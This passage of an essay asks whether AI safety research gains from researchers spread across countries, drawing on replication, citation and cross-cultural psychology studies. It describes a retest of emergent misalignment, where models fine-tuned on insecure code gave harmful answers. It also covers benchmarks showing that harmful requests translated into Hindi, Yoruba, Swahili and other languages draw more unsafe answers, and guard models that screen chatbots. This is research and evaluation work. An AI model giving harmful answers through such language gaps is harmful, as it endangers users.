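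The novelty measure depends on which sources a paper cites, not on what the paper finds or how well it argues. A paper that announces a new bacterium may score as unoriginal because it cites only the usual microbiology journals, while a badly argued paper that cites machine learning and primatology will score as novel. The measure also can't detect a new question in a paper that uses familiar sources, such as one that tests for caste bias but cites only the standard papers on bias tests.

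### Novelty by country

Wagner and colleagues studied international teams. If location affects how researchers think, papers from different countries should also differ, even when their authors don't work with anyone abroad. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) uses the same kind of score to compare 38 countries and regions. It covers 26 million journal articles from 1990 to 2019 that had enough information about where their authors worked.

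Each percentage below is their count of one kind of paper divided by the country's total. The last column is for papers that are both highly novel and highly conventional, which are the most likely to become heavily cited.

| Country | Highly novel | Novel and conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 43.4% | 6.2% |
| India | 39.7% | 7.9% |
| China | 39.2% | 10.5% |
| United States | 38.4% | 8.6% |
| United Kingdom | 36.5% | 6.9% |
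| South Africa | 35.0% | 5.0% |
| Russia | 29.4% | 5.6% |

Most countries had similar novelty shares. Of the 38 countries, Egypt had the highest share and Russia the lowest, but the United States, China and India differed by little more than one percentage point. Shares varied more in the last column, where China's was about twice South Africa's.

Some of these differences come from what each country studies. In the 2010s, about 52% of chemistry papers were highly novel, a much higher share than in subjects such as sociology and economics, so a country with many chemists will look original. China's high share of papers that were both novel and conventional came mainly from materials science, chemistry and computer science.

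Chinese papers were less likely than average to be novel in the 1990s but more likely by the 2010s, while several Western countries moved the other way. A change this fast probably reflects funding, working conditions and choice of subject more than a lasting national way of thinking. This suggests that where people work can affect what they produce, but the effect may depend on policies that other countries could copy.

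Ke and colleagues found that in the 2010s, the United States and the United Kingdom both had a higher share of novel papers in computer science than the world average. Critics of the AI safety hubs might expect computer science in these countries to be unusually conventional, but the finding is only weak evidence against them, because most computer scientists in the two countries work outside the hubs. Ke and colleagues also left out conference papers, which include much of the best-known work in AI.

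### What carries over to AI safety

Citations measure attention, and a mistaken paper can get plenty of it. Suppose a team publishes a popular safety test that is flawed because models can recognise it and behave well on it. Every lab that uses the test will cite the paper, and a later paper that explains the flaw may get far fewer citations. A 10% gain in citations therefore doesn't mean that a mixed team is more likely to be right.

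The audience effect could still help AI safety. If people in the hubs rarely read work from elsewhere, a researcher in Nairobi who finds a serious flaw in a test may need a co-author in Berkeley for anyone there to notice. With one, the field would correct the mistake sooner, even if the co-author added nothing to the research. But the co-author would help a wrong result spread too, and researchers without a contact in a hub would be no better off.

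The findings on ethnicity are even harder to apply to geography, because the diversity score is based on team members' names, not their locations. Four researchers in one Berkeley office get the highest possible score for a team of their size if their names are Chinese, Indian, Russian and English, while four researchers in London, Nairobi, São Paulo and Singapore score zero if they all have English names. If the advantage of ethnic diversity is real, the existing hubs could gain it by recruiting more ethnically diverse teams.

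Like the review by Wallrich and colleagues, these studies don't cover whole fields, and what is good for a team may not be good for its field. Suppose there are 20 researchers in London and 20 in Nairobi, and that people in each city have different blind spots. If they form ten mixed teams of four, each team has a better chance of noticing its own mistakes before it publishes. But the ten teams are much alike, so if one misses a mistake, the others could easily miss it too. If they form five teams in each city instead, each paper may contain more errors, but the teams in Nairobi can review the work from London without having helped produce it.

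Citation counts can't show which arrangement leaves fewer errors in published research. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the papers' claims were true and whether independent teams were better at finding the false ones.

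## Do separate research groups catch more errors?

Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, compared published biomedical claims with experiments performed by robots. They found that claims from separate groups held up better than claims from overlapping groups. They couldn't show that separation was the reason, and they didn't look at where the groups worked.

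### Checking claims against robots

Each claim was that a particular chemical makes a particular human gene more or less active. For example, one claim was that benzo(a)pyrene, a chemical in tobacco smoke, reduces the activity of the gene SLC22A3. Danchev and colleagues took the claims from a database of findings in journal articles. For 51,292 of them, robots had tested the same chemical and gene in LINCS L1000, a programme at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts that exposed many kinds of cell to thousands of chemicals at different doses. The researchers combined all the robots' results for each chemical and gene into one score. They counted a claim as replicated if the score showed the gene's activity changing in the direction claimed.

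Because an effect can go in only two directions, about half the claims should match by chance. The actual rate was 55.6%, compared with 50.3% when the researchers shuffled the robots' scores at random. It was 60.4% for the 21,181 claims where the robots' experiments showed a consistent effect across cells and doses. The later analyses use only these claims. Those with about seven supporting papers on average replicated 45.5% more often than chance, compared with 19.0% for those that mostly rested on a single paper.

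The robots' results could also be wrong. A chemical might affect a gene in a patient's liver but not in the cells that the programme used. Danchev and colleagues argue that the data don't have to be free from error, because the results weren't influenced by pressure to agree with colleagues or defend an earlier paper. Any mistakes therefore shouldn't favour one group of scientists over another.

### Scoring independence

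Danchev and colleagues scored how separate the research on a claim was by comparing every pair of papers about it. For each pair, they divided the number of shared authors by the total number of different authors across the two papers. If two papers have four authors each and share two, the overlap is 2/6, or about 0.33. The independence score is 1 minus the average overlap across all pairs. If a third paper shares no authors with the first two, the average overlap is 0.33/3, or 0.11, and the claim scores 0.89. The researchers did the same with methods and with the earlier work that each paper cited.

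They also measured centralisation, which is high when a few people write most of the papers on a claim and everyone else writes one. They used the Gini coefficient, which usually measures income inequality, with papers in place of income.

A claim with one paper can't have a score, so this part of the study covers 2,493 claims with several findings, from 1,282 papers. These are the results when each measure is the only predictor:

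| Measure | Odds ratio for replication | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Support in the literature | 23.20 | 9.08–59.3 |
| Social independence (authors) | 6.31 | 4.07–9.79 |
| Methodological independence | 6.30 | 3.44–11.53 |
| Knowledge independence (references) | 5.53 | 2.58–11.84 |
| Centralisation | 0.36 | 0.27–0.48 |

Each odds ratio compares the highest value in the data with the lowest. For example, if claims with the least independent authors replicated half the time, an odds ratio of 6.31 would mean that claims with the most independent authors replicated about 86% of the time. Most claims differ from each other much less than these two extremes do. The average claim had fewer than three findings, so many scores depend on a single pair of papers.

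### People or methods

The figures for authors and methods are almost identical, but each includes part of the other's effect, because people who work together tend to use the same techniques and read the same papers. The similarity therefore doesn't show that the critics of the hubs and the people who put variety of method first are equally right. When Danchev and colleagues put all the measures into one model, centralisation and support in the literature accounted for most of what the other measures had seemed to explain.

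Variety of method may still matter. Centralisation could predict replication partly because one dominant scientist spreads one technique. To separate the effect of independent teams from that of varied methods, researchers would need many claims that unconnected teams had tested with the same method, and many that one team had tested with several methods.

Support in the literature was the strongest single predictor of whether a claim would replicate. In the model, though, a widely supported claim was about 45% more likely to replicate if its research community was decentralised. If all the support came from a centralised community, the claim was about as likely to replicate as one from a single paper. A safety method with ten favourable papers from one circle of co-authors might therefore deserve little more trust than a method with one.

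### When co-authors agree

Papers that shared an author agreed on the direction of an effect 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers by separate teams. So the separate teams, which agreed less often, made claims that replicated more often.

These rates also give a rough estimate of the correlation between papers' errors, which is used in the earlier formulas for groups of judges. Two papers disagree when one is right about the direction and the other is wrong. If each has the same chance *q* of being right, they disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*)(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation of their errors. Papers with shared authors disagreed about a tenth as often as papers by separate teams. If both kinds were equally accurate, the correlation for papers with shared authors was about 0.9 or higher.

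The correlation between separate teams' errors is much harder to estimate. An 88.9% agreement rate is what independent errors would produce if the teams' papers were right 94% of the time, but if they were right only 72% of the time, the correlation would be about 0.7. The correlation could easily be well above zero, because scientists may not publish results that contradict the literature. Danchev and colleagues suspect this happens often, and it would make teams on different continents seem to agree.

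These figures are all for papers that test the same claim and share an author. They don't apply to researchers who only share a city, such as Berkeley, which is a much weaker connection.

### Why outside labs choose some claims

Separate teams might catch errors, or they might prefer to study claims that are true. In *Will decentralised collaboration increase the robustness of scientific findings in biomedical research?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman suspected that outside labs are more interested in results that apply widely. If so, claims studied by many teams would replicate more often even if the extra teams corrected no errors.

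Evans replied that outside labs can't know which claims are right before they start. He thinks it is much more likely that labs avoid publishing results that contradict their own earlier work. Danchev added that if claims stayed within one group only because they were hard to generalise, the group's own papers should sometimes conflict, and they almost never did.

Their replies are only partly convincing. A lab that repeats an experiment with the same cells and supplier can get the same result every time, even if no other lab could, so near-perfect agreement doesn't require anyone to hide anything. Outside labs also don't need to know the answer in advance, because a large effect or a plausible mechanism in the first paper could be enough to attract them. The study's own figures fit this explanation. The first papers on claims that later gained strong support matched the robots' results 72.0%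 of the time, compared with 60.1% for claims that mostly never got a second paper. Danchev accepted that the findings show an association, not a cause.

Mark Tuttle, who had sent Gelman the press release, offered another possible explanation. He pointed out that independent groups are often rivals, and so more inclined to criticise each other. If rivalry is what matters, two competing labs on the same street could catch as many errors as two labs in different countries.

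Danchev and colleagues also found that when authors had confirmed their own claim early on, later research on it was much more centralised. They think this may discourage outsiders from entering. Some of the difference is automatic, because an author who writes a second paper on a claim raises its centralisation score. In *Detecting signal from science* (2020), a study of how genes regulate each other, information about research communities also helped to predict experimental results, which gives the general idea some further support.

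The study didn't include location as a predictor. A claim studied by three labs in Boston could get a perfect score for social independence, while one studied by a single team spread over three continents could get a low score. The study therefore supports having several teams that don't share members, but provides much less evidence about how far apart they should be.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

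Outsiders can't correct a field if they are reluctant to enter it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied this using 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. These early deaths provide a natural experiment because they removed dominant figures for reasons mostly unrelated to the state of their fields.

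For each scientist, Azoulay and colleagues used a search algorithm from the US National Library of Medicine to find papers on the same narrow topics, regardless of who had written them. This produced 3,076 small subfields. They compared these with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive, and left out the leading scientists' own papers.

After a star scientist's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years, this increase had made up for the lost papers. Most of the researchers behind it had published little or nothing in the subfield before, so they were not established rivals. They worked on the subfield's main questions but drew on newer ideas and research from outside it. The growth was strongest in papers that didn't cite the star.

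Other scientists received this work well. Outsiders published about 38% more papers that ranked among the most-cited 1% of all biomedical articles, while their number of papers in the bottom quarter hardly changed. But Azoulay and colleagues stress that the newcomers didn't necessarily overturn what the field believed. Their work wasn't radical on a measure of disruption similar to Lin and colleagues'.

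The stars don't seem to have kept people out deliberately. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on panels that review federal grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders didn't want to challenge someone so prominent. Entry rose by about 13% after the death of a star with above-median citations, compared with about 4% for the others. Entry seemed weaker where the remaining scientists often wrote papers together, or where the star's collaborators held influential positions, although many of these differences could be due to chance.

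If people in AI safety behave similarly, a critic might avoid a topic because a famous researcher dominates it, and moving to another city wouldn't change that. The study doesn't report where the newcomers lived. Some may have worked in the same building as the star, since anyone who had never written a paper with the star counted as a non-collaborator.

The newcomers' total output didn't increase, so their new papers replaced work they would have done on other subjects. Azoulay and colleagues don't conclude that fields would be better off without stars. They suggest that gatekeeping may help a young field, because shared assumptions and methods let people build on each other's work. AI safety is young enough for this to matter, but it hasn't yet established which of its assumptions are true, so researchers could build a lot of work on a mistaken one.

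### A retest from Jerusalem

AI safety has no equivalent of the robots' experiments, so independent checks depend on somebody choosing to redo a study. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) is one of the clearest examples of such a check. Schreiber and Goldstein work at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, outside the main hubs, and have no apparent connection to the team whose finding they retested.

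In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write code with security flaws. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, including some about harming people. This finding, called emergent misalignment, worried many researchers because it suggested that a company could make a model broadly dangerous by training it on one narrow task.

The best-known result came from eight questions that the original team chose after seeing the answers, because those answers were interesting. About 20% of answers to those questions were misaligned, compared with 6% for 48 questions the team had chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote a broader test of 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the model would do if someone betrayed its trust. They trained one copy of each model on flawed code and another on secure code, then compared how the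 copies completed the sentences. The secure-code copy served as a control because any extra training can make a model behave slightly worse.

The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, though it was smaller. On the original eight questions, 7.5% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.2% from the copy trained on secure code. Schreiber and Goldstein then tried 12 models that anyone can download, training each twice with different random settings. Only two became misaligned both times, three did so once, and six never did. The last model showed no effect in its first run, and some data from its second run were missing. The two that became misaligned both times were very large models, but it is hard to be sure from two cases that size was the cause.

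They also saved copies of the models during training and found that the models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. But when they trained the models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and stopping early couldn't prevent this without losing much of the training. The paper's title makes the problem sound more avoidable than these results suggest.

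The retest narrowed the original finding but didn't refute it. A developer who had read only the first paper might have expected almost any model to react like GPT-4o. The original team deserves some of the credit, since it had published the lower figure for the 48 questions and suspected that size mattered.

Little of this seems to depend on being in Jerusalem. Schreiber and Goldstein used more questions, more models and more repetitions, as a team in Berkeley could have. They also graded their main test with Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model that many researchers in the hubs use too. Its grades agreed only moderately with those of a second grader, from OpenAI. If the usual graders misjudge some kinds of answer, teams that rely on them will make the same mistake wherever they are.

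### How often anyone checks

There is no good estimate of how many AI safety findings would replicate, though the social sciences now have one. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) repeated tests of 274 claims from 164 papers, with samples large enough to detect nearly any effect of the original size, and confirmed 151 of them (55.1%). Nobody seems to have tried anything similar in AI safety, where the evidence is mostly individual retests and people's impressions.

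Those impressions are fairly negative. One researcher who rebuilt other people's interpretability experiments from scratch thinks that many safety papers contain important bugs and poor design choices that mostly go unnoticed. A co-author of several safety papers agreed that many don't replicate well, but said that they often replicate in part, and that whether this is a problem depends on what the papers claimed. When another forum user said that replication failures were common, a reader complained that he hadn't named any.

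Part of the difficulty is that "replication" can mean several things. Many AI researchers publish their code, so anyone can run it and get the same numbers, but rerunning it also reproduces any bugs. Rewriting the code from the description is more likely to expose them. A new test of the same idea, like the one from Jerusalem, can also show that the original questions were misleading. In Danchev and colleagues' terms, a team that runs someone else's code has social independence but almost no methodological independence.

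At least one group wants to make retests routine. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* lists what its organisers would consider when choosing papers: whether a result affects policy or frontier labs' practices, whether other important research depends on it, how much a retest would cost, and whether the paper seems unlikely to replicate. They would like to finish some retests within weeks of publication. Their approach is a sensible way to find important errors quickly, but it would give a poor estimate of the field's overall error rate because they would deliberately pick some of the most doubtful papers.

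Rebuilding an experiment takes a long time and earns little credit, so who pays for the work may matter more than where it happens. A researcher in Berkeley who expects to ask the original authors' friends for her next grant has a reason to choose a different project. A university salary in Jerusalem would remove much of that pressure, but so would a permanent post at Stanford or a government job in London, such as those held by critics of scheming research.

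## What psychology learned from studying mostly Western people

Separate teams can check each other's work and still share a mistake if they all study the same kind of people. For decades, psychologists ran most of their experiments on people in Western countries, often their own students, and reported the results as facts about humans in general. This is probably the best-known case of a science that drew on too few places, so it is a natural precedent for critics of the AI safety hubs. But psychology's problem came mainly from whom it studied, and only indirectly from where the psychologists worked.

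### Who was in the experiments

Jeffrey Arnett's *The neglected 95%* (2008) tallied authors and subjects by country for articles in six leading journals of the American Psychological Association. From 2003 to 2007, 68% of subjects were in the United States, which has about 5% of the world's population, and 96% were in Western industrialised countries, which together have about 12%. Of the first authors, 73% worked at American universities and 99% at Western ones.

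In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) built on his count and called these subjects WEIRD, meaning that they come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. In the leading journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses. Henrich and colleagues also cite a survey of 20 sciences in which psychology was the most American, with 70% of its citations coming from the United States, compared with 37% in chemistry, even though what psychology studies varies more between societies.

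According to Henrich and colleagues, researchers could safely generalise from a narrow sample if there were good evidence that people everywhere are much alike in the relevant way, or if the sample were near the middle of the human range. They reviewed studies that compared societies and concluded that WEIRD people are often at one extreme of that range. They still expected humans to have a great deal of psychology in common, but argued that nobody could tell which findings were universal by testing only WEIRD people.

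### Offers in the ultimatum game

One of their main cases is the ultimatum game. An experimenter gives one player money and asks her to offer part of it to a stranger. If he accepts, they divide the money as she proposed, and if he refuses, neither gets anything. They play once and never learn each other's identity. If both cared only about money, he would accept any offer, so she would offer as little as possible.

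Students in America, Europe and Asia, by contrast, typically offer 40% to 50% of the money and often refuse offers below about 30%. By the mid-1990s, researchers were treating such results as evidence of motives that had evolved in all humans.

In 2000, Martin Nowak and two colleagues tried to explain the results with an evolutionary model. Their first version didn't match the students' behaviour, but when they let the players learn how their partners had behaved in earlier rounds, the model produced offers and refusals much like the students'. They concluded that humans had evolved to be fair, and to punish unfairness, because their reputations depended on it.

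Henrich and other researchers took this game and related ones to 23 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers in Africa, the Amazon, Oceania, Siberia and New Guinea. People in some of the smallest societies made low offers and accepted them, much as the first version of Nowak's model had predicted.

In the second round of this research, which covered 15 societies, American adults made the second-highest average offers, behind the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea. In a version where the other player can't refuse, the Americans gave the most, nearly twice as much as the Hadza of Tanzania or the Tsimane of Bolivia.

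Willingness to punish differed even more. The researchers measured it by the offer that would earn a proposer the most money on average, given how often people refuse each amount. Suppose the players have $10 to divide and everyone accepts $5. If half of people refuse $1, offering $1 earns the proposer $4.50 on average, so offering $5 is better. If only a fifth refuse $1, offering it earns $7.20 on average, so $1 is better. The most profitable offer was five times as high among the Americans and the Sursurunga as in 70% of the other societies.

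People offered more in societies that depended more on markets, and in those that took part in a world religion. The students may therefore have been following rules their societies had developed for dealing with money and strangers. People in almost half the small-scale societies tended to refuse very generous offers, which undergraduates don't do.

Henrich and colleagues ask what would have happened if Nowak's team had been Tsimane and had seen only Tsimane results. The first version of their model would have fit those results, so the team would have had no reason to add reputation. Either way, the theorists could have reasoned well and still reached a conclusion that was true only of the people in their data.

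Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, suggest that people may have understood the game differently, so these results don't necessarily mean that some societies care less about fairness. For example, a villager might see the money as a visitor's gift to him, while a student sees it as a test of fairness. They could then make very different offers even if they would divide a day's catch in the same way. An experimenter would need to know the villagers well to tell which explanation was right.

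### The Müller-Lyer illusion

The other case involves the Müller-Lyer illusion, which consists of two lines of the same length. One has an ordinary arrowhead at each end, while the other has reversed arrowheads that open outwards. Most readers would probably see the second line as longer.

In the 1960s, Marshall Segall and colleagues showed the illusion to nearly 2,000 people in 16 groups around the world, varying the lengths of the lines to find the point at which they looked equal. For American undergraduates, the line with ordinary arrowheads had to be about a fifth longer than the other to look equal. For San foragers in the Kalahari, the difference was indistinguishable from zero, so they didn't seem to see the illusion.

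Segall's team suggested that people who grow up among square rooms and boxes learn to read these angles as corners, which makes them misjudge the lengths. Henrich and colleagues featured the illusion prominently in their review and asked what psychologists can safely assume is universal if something as basic as seeing a line depends on upbringing.

In *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, Amir and Firestone (2025) argue that the cultural explanation is almost certainly false. Researchers trained guppies to swim towards the longer of two lines for food, and the fish then preferred the line with reversed arrowheads. People also experience the illusion when they feel raised lines with their fingers, and it is about as strong in people blind from birth as in sighted people.

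The most striking evidence comes from nine children in north India who had severe cataracts, apparently from birth. Surgeons gave each child a new lens in one eye, and all nine saw the illusion when researchers tested them shortly after removing the eyepatch. If each child had guessed once, the chance of this result would have been 1 in 512. The children only said which line looked longer, so the test can't show whether growing up among square rooms would have made the illusion stronger. But it is strong evidence that people don't need that experience to see the illusion.

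Amir and Firestone also found serious problems in the data from the 1960s:

- Segall's team discarded people whose answers suggested confusion, including those who gave the illusory answer every time. This removed more than half of some groups. With everyone included, the Zulu group was closer to the Western ones.
- Many of the testers relied on interpreters and weren't sure what people had been told. One admitted to an impulse to correct unexpected answers.
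- Only two of the non-Western groups, the San and the Zulu, lived mainly in round shelters. The Bété of Ivory Coast had rectangular houses but were among the least affected by the illusion.

Other studies had produced conflicting results too. In 1905, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported that forest-dwelling people in southern India saw a stronger illusion than English people did.

Segall's team discussed several of these problems, but later writers rarely mentioned them. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* reports that Amir learned the cultural explanation in graduate school and heard about the contrary studies only after contacting the cognitive scientist Firestone. Psychologists who warned against untested assumptions had been repeating a doubtful claim, perhaps because it supported their case so well.

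Culture may still affect vision in other ways. A circle looks smaller when larger circles surround it, and one team found that this illusion was weaker among the Himba of Namibia than among English people. Researchers who later tested rural Namibians also reported large differences on other illusions. Amir and Firestone themselves find the broader argument about WEIRD samples mostly convincing, and their objections don't affect the results of the ultimatum game.

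### Whether narrow samples explain the failures

In the 2010s, psychologists repeated many well-known experiments and often failed to reproduce the results. One possible reason was that the original results were true only of certain populations. If so, a result that could not be reproduced in one country should often have been reproducible in another.

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 28 published findings. The researchers recruited 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories, and tried each finding on about half the samples. Overall, 15 of the 28 (54%) produced a statistically significant effect in the original direction.

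In *Many Labs 2*, only 11 of the 28 findings varied between samples by more than chance, and most of these were among the largest effects. Only one of the effects that were close to zero overall varied significantly, so the findings that failed to replicate mostly failed everywhere. Results also differed little between more and less WEIRD countries.

This suggests that other problems did more damage. Undark's *Psychology Still Skews Western and Affluent. Can It Be Fixed?* reports that psychologists mostly blamed careless experiments and bad statistics, although some think the lack of diverse samples also contributed. Adding laboratories in more countries wouldn't have helped much if they had all used the same bad methods.

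But *Many Labs 2* wasn't a good test of how much culture matters. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues re-examined its data in *A Problem in Theory and More* and found that the study had little chance of detecting cultural differences even where they existed. A better study would start with a theory of which effects should vary between which cultures, then recruit enough people to check. The eight authors include Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, who had an obvious interest in defending their argument. But the team also reported that other ways of measuring culture barely changed the original conclusions.

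Klein and colleagues tested people in laboratories and online, so they didn't reach groups like the Tsimane. Their results are good evidence that cultural differences didn't cause most of these 28 findings to fail. They are much weaker evidence about how often a finding that holds among students would also hold in a Bolivian village.

### Narrow subjects and narrow researchers

Arnett and two colleagues repeated his count for 2014 to 2018 in *The Neglected 95% Revisited* (2021). The American share of both authors and samples had fallen to a little over 60%, mainly because other English-speaking and Western European countries had gained. The non-Western share had hardly changed in ten years. Only 4% to 5% of authors and samples came from the "majority world" (roughly Africa, Asia and Latin America), compared with about 4% of subjects from outside the West in the first count.

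In a recent analysis of the journal *Psychological Science*, described in Undark, 94% of the studies that reported their participants' nationality used only WEIRD samples. More than 90% of the papers gave no information about participants' income or social class. Better reporting would make such counts easier.

Where researchers work influences whom they study. In Arnett's first count, the subjects' countries closely matched the authors', probably because testing people at your own university is cheap and easy. A narrow group of researchers thus indirectly limited the range of psychology's evidence.

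But researchers in new places may still study the same kinds of people. In the social psychology journal, 80% of the samples from outside the United States consisted only of psychology undergraduates, a higher share than among the American samples. A psychologist in La Paz could reach the Tsimane more easily than one in Chicago could, but she might well test her own students, who probably have more in common with students in Chicago than the Tsimane do.

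Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, who exposed the problem, also worked in the West. All three were at the University of British Columbia in Canada, which put them in the same 99% as the psychologists they criticised. They succeeded because they used evidence from elsewhere, some of which Henrich had helped to collect. Amir and Firestone, who challenged the best-known example in the critique, work at American universities. They drew on studies of fish, touch and restored sight that the earlier debate had mostly ignored or that came after it.

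Psychologists might still have asked sooner whether students in Illinois were typical if many more of them had been African or Asian, though there is no way to test this. More than 40 years passed between Segall's book and the paper by Henrich and colleagues.

### Where AI safety has the same problem

The closest parallel is in research that uses people's judgements as data. Many developers show people pairs of answers from a model, ask which they prefer, and train the model to give more answers of the preferred kind. If all these people live in the United States, the model learns American preferences. Testing it on more Americans won't reveal the problem, because they will tend to like the same answers. The risk is similar when people decide which outputs are harmful, since the research on safety raters found that such judgements vary somewhat between cultures.

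Studies of how people use AI could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a company wants to know whether people trust a chatbot's medical advice too much. It tests Americans and finds that most check with a doctor before acting on anything serious. This may be true of Americans, but it would be a poor guide to what happens in a village a day's journey from the nearest clinic.

The best count of where AI research gets its samples comes from FAccT, a leading conference on the fairness, accountability and transparency of AI and other computer systems. Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), in *WEIRD FAccTs*, examined 128 papers from 2018 to 2022 that studied people, or data about people, from identifiable countries. Of these, 84% used only Western participants and 63% used only Americans. Most of the papers that added variety were by researchers who had interviewed or surveyed local people.

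These figures can't be compared directly with Arnett's, because they count papers and his count subjects. FAccT also belongs more to AI ethics than to AI safety. But the samples were overwhelmingly Western even though FAccT researchers study how technology affects different groups of people, and one would expect them to be more careful than most about whom they sample.

In AI safety, the more common problem may be that researchers study no people at all. Silva and Oduro found so few studies of people in safety papers that safety researchers can rarely repeat psychology's mistake of relying on mostly Western subjects. They can easily make a worse mistake, though, by assuming something about users or supervisors without testing it on anybody.

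Research on the internal workings of models is very different, because everyone who downloads a model gets the same copy. This meets the first condition Henrich and colleagues set for generalising safely, as long as the claim is only about that model.

Researchers who test one or two famous models and then make claims about language models in general are generalizing much as psychologists did from undergraduates. For example, GPT-4o showed emergent misalignment after training on flawed code, but most of the other models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on such code didn't reliably react the same way. Testing a wider range of models would address this problem, and anyone with enough computing power can do that from anywhere.

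Some research falls in between. To build a detector for signs of a harmful plan inside a network, people first need examples labeled as harmful or harmless. The network's activity is the same wherever people measure it, but the labels depend on who supplied them.

A safety team in Berkeley could correct much of this without hiring researchers abroad, by paying people in Nairobi to rate answers online. It could have the results within days. But the team would find it harder to learn how those people understood the question, or whether it was the right question to ask in Nairobi. Baumard and Sperber's objection to the ultimatum game applies here too, and a colleague who lives in Nairobi would be much more likely to notice a misunderstanding.

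## Which blind spots have been shown, and would researchers elsewhere have seen them?

Critics of the hubs say that the field has overlooked many things, from caste to countries with weak courts. Each of these supports the case for geographic diversity only if the critics can show three things:

1. Researchers missed it, and didn't just decide to work on something else.
2. Missing it led to a false conclusion or left people exposed to harm.
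3. Someone noticed it because of where they lived, and people in the hubs would probably have taken longer.

The strongest candidate is safety testing in languages other than English. It clearly meets the first two conditions, but whether it meets the third is much more doubtful.

### Unsafe answers in other languages

In September 2026, Gaikwad, an independent researcher in Bengaluru, published a small test of this problem in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*. Gaikwad gave 75 harmful requests, in English and five other languages, to Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model that anyone can download. The requests came from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark (a fixed set of test questions). Fifty were standard and 25 were "contextual", meaning they came with background text. Another model then labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

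| Language | Unsafe, standard (of 50) | Unsafe, contextual (of 25) | Unsafe, total (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 (0%) |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 (6.7%) |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 (9.3%) |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 (9.3%) |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 (10.7%) |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 (10.7%) |

In the five other languages together, 35 of 375 answers were unsafe (9.3%). If the model were equally likely to fail in all six languages, the chance that none of the 35 failures would be in English would be less than 0.2%. The figures for single languages are much less certain. In Yoruba, 6 of 25 answers were unsafe, which is consistent with a true rate of about 12% to 43%.

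Gaikwad calls the result an existence proof, and it has considerable limits. He tested one small model, which Meta had released two years earlier. Software translated all the requests, and no Yoruba speaker read the answers labelled unsafe. When he counted only the requests that two translation systems rendered similarly, the rates changed by at most 2.4 percentage points, but he had no equivalent check on the labels. He also left out 25 requests about copyright, because the model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones, so its failure in Yoruba wasn't evidence about safety.

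Gaikwad's rates are far below the 79% that another team reported in 2023 for GPT-4 in low-resource languages (those with little digital text). He thinks the gap is consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. But Meta released Llama 3.1 less than a year after the GPT-4 test, and the two studies used different models, so we can't tell from this comparison how much safety training has improved.

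Researchers had known about the general problem for some time. *All Languages Matter* (2023) reported that four widely used models were all less safe in other languages than in English.

### How much of the gap remains

The best current models have nearly closed the gap, at least in one recent test. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, compared models in English and ten African languages, using situations specific to each country. These are some of their scores for how well a model's answers handled safety and risk, out of 100:

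| Model | African languages | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 |

The difference was about 2 points for Luna, an OpenAI model, and 44 points for the model that Gaikwad tested. So the problem is much smaller for people who can pay for the best commercial models than for people running a small free model on their own computers. Another OpenAI model graded the answers, so Luna's scores may be somewhat too high.

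The models' poor language skills complicate all these results. Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to help with a harmful request only because their answer was garbled or incomplete. A researcher who counted every unhelpful answer as a refusal would overestimate how safe these models are.

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by counting off-target answers separately. Models generally refused less in African languages than in English, but they didn't always give more harmful answers. GPT-3.5's refusals fell from 56% to 18%, but its harmful answers hardly changed (40% and 38%) because it often misunderstood the request. Harmful answers rose from 5.8% to 9.3% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 17.9% to 11.6% for Grok 4.3. Models refused least when the requests were about African situations, which suggests that translating an English test isn't enough.

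Akinode and colleagues also had native speakers check a sample of the automated labels. The speakers agreed less often in languages with fewer resources, which is a reason to be cautious about Gaikwad's unchecked labels.

### What UbuntuGuard tested

Gaikwad also relies on *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models can supervise other models. Many companies use a separate "guard" model to screen a chatbot's conversations. Abdullahi and colleagues gave 15 models, some designed as guards, a set of rules and a conversation, and asked each model whether the chatbot had broken the rules.

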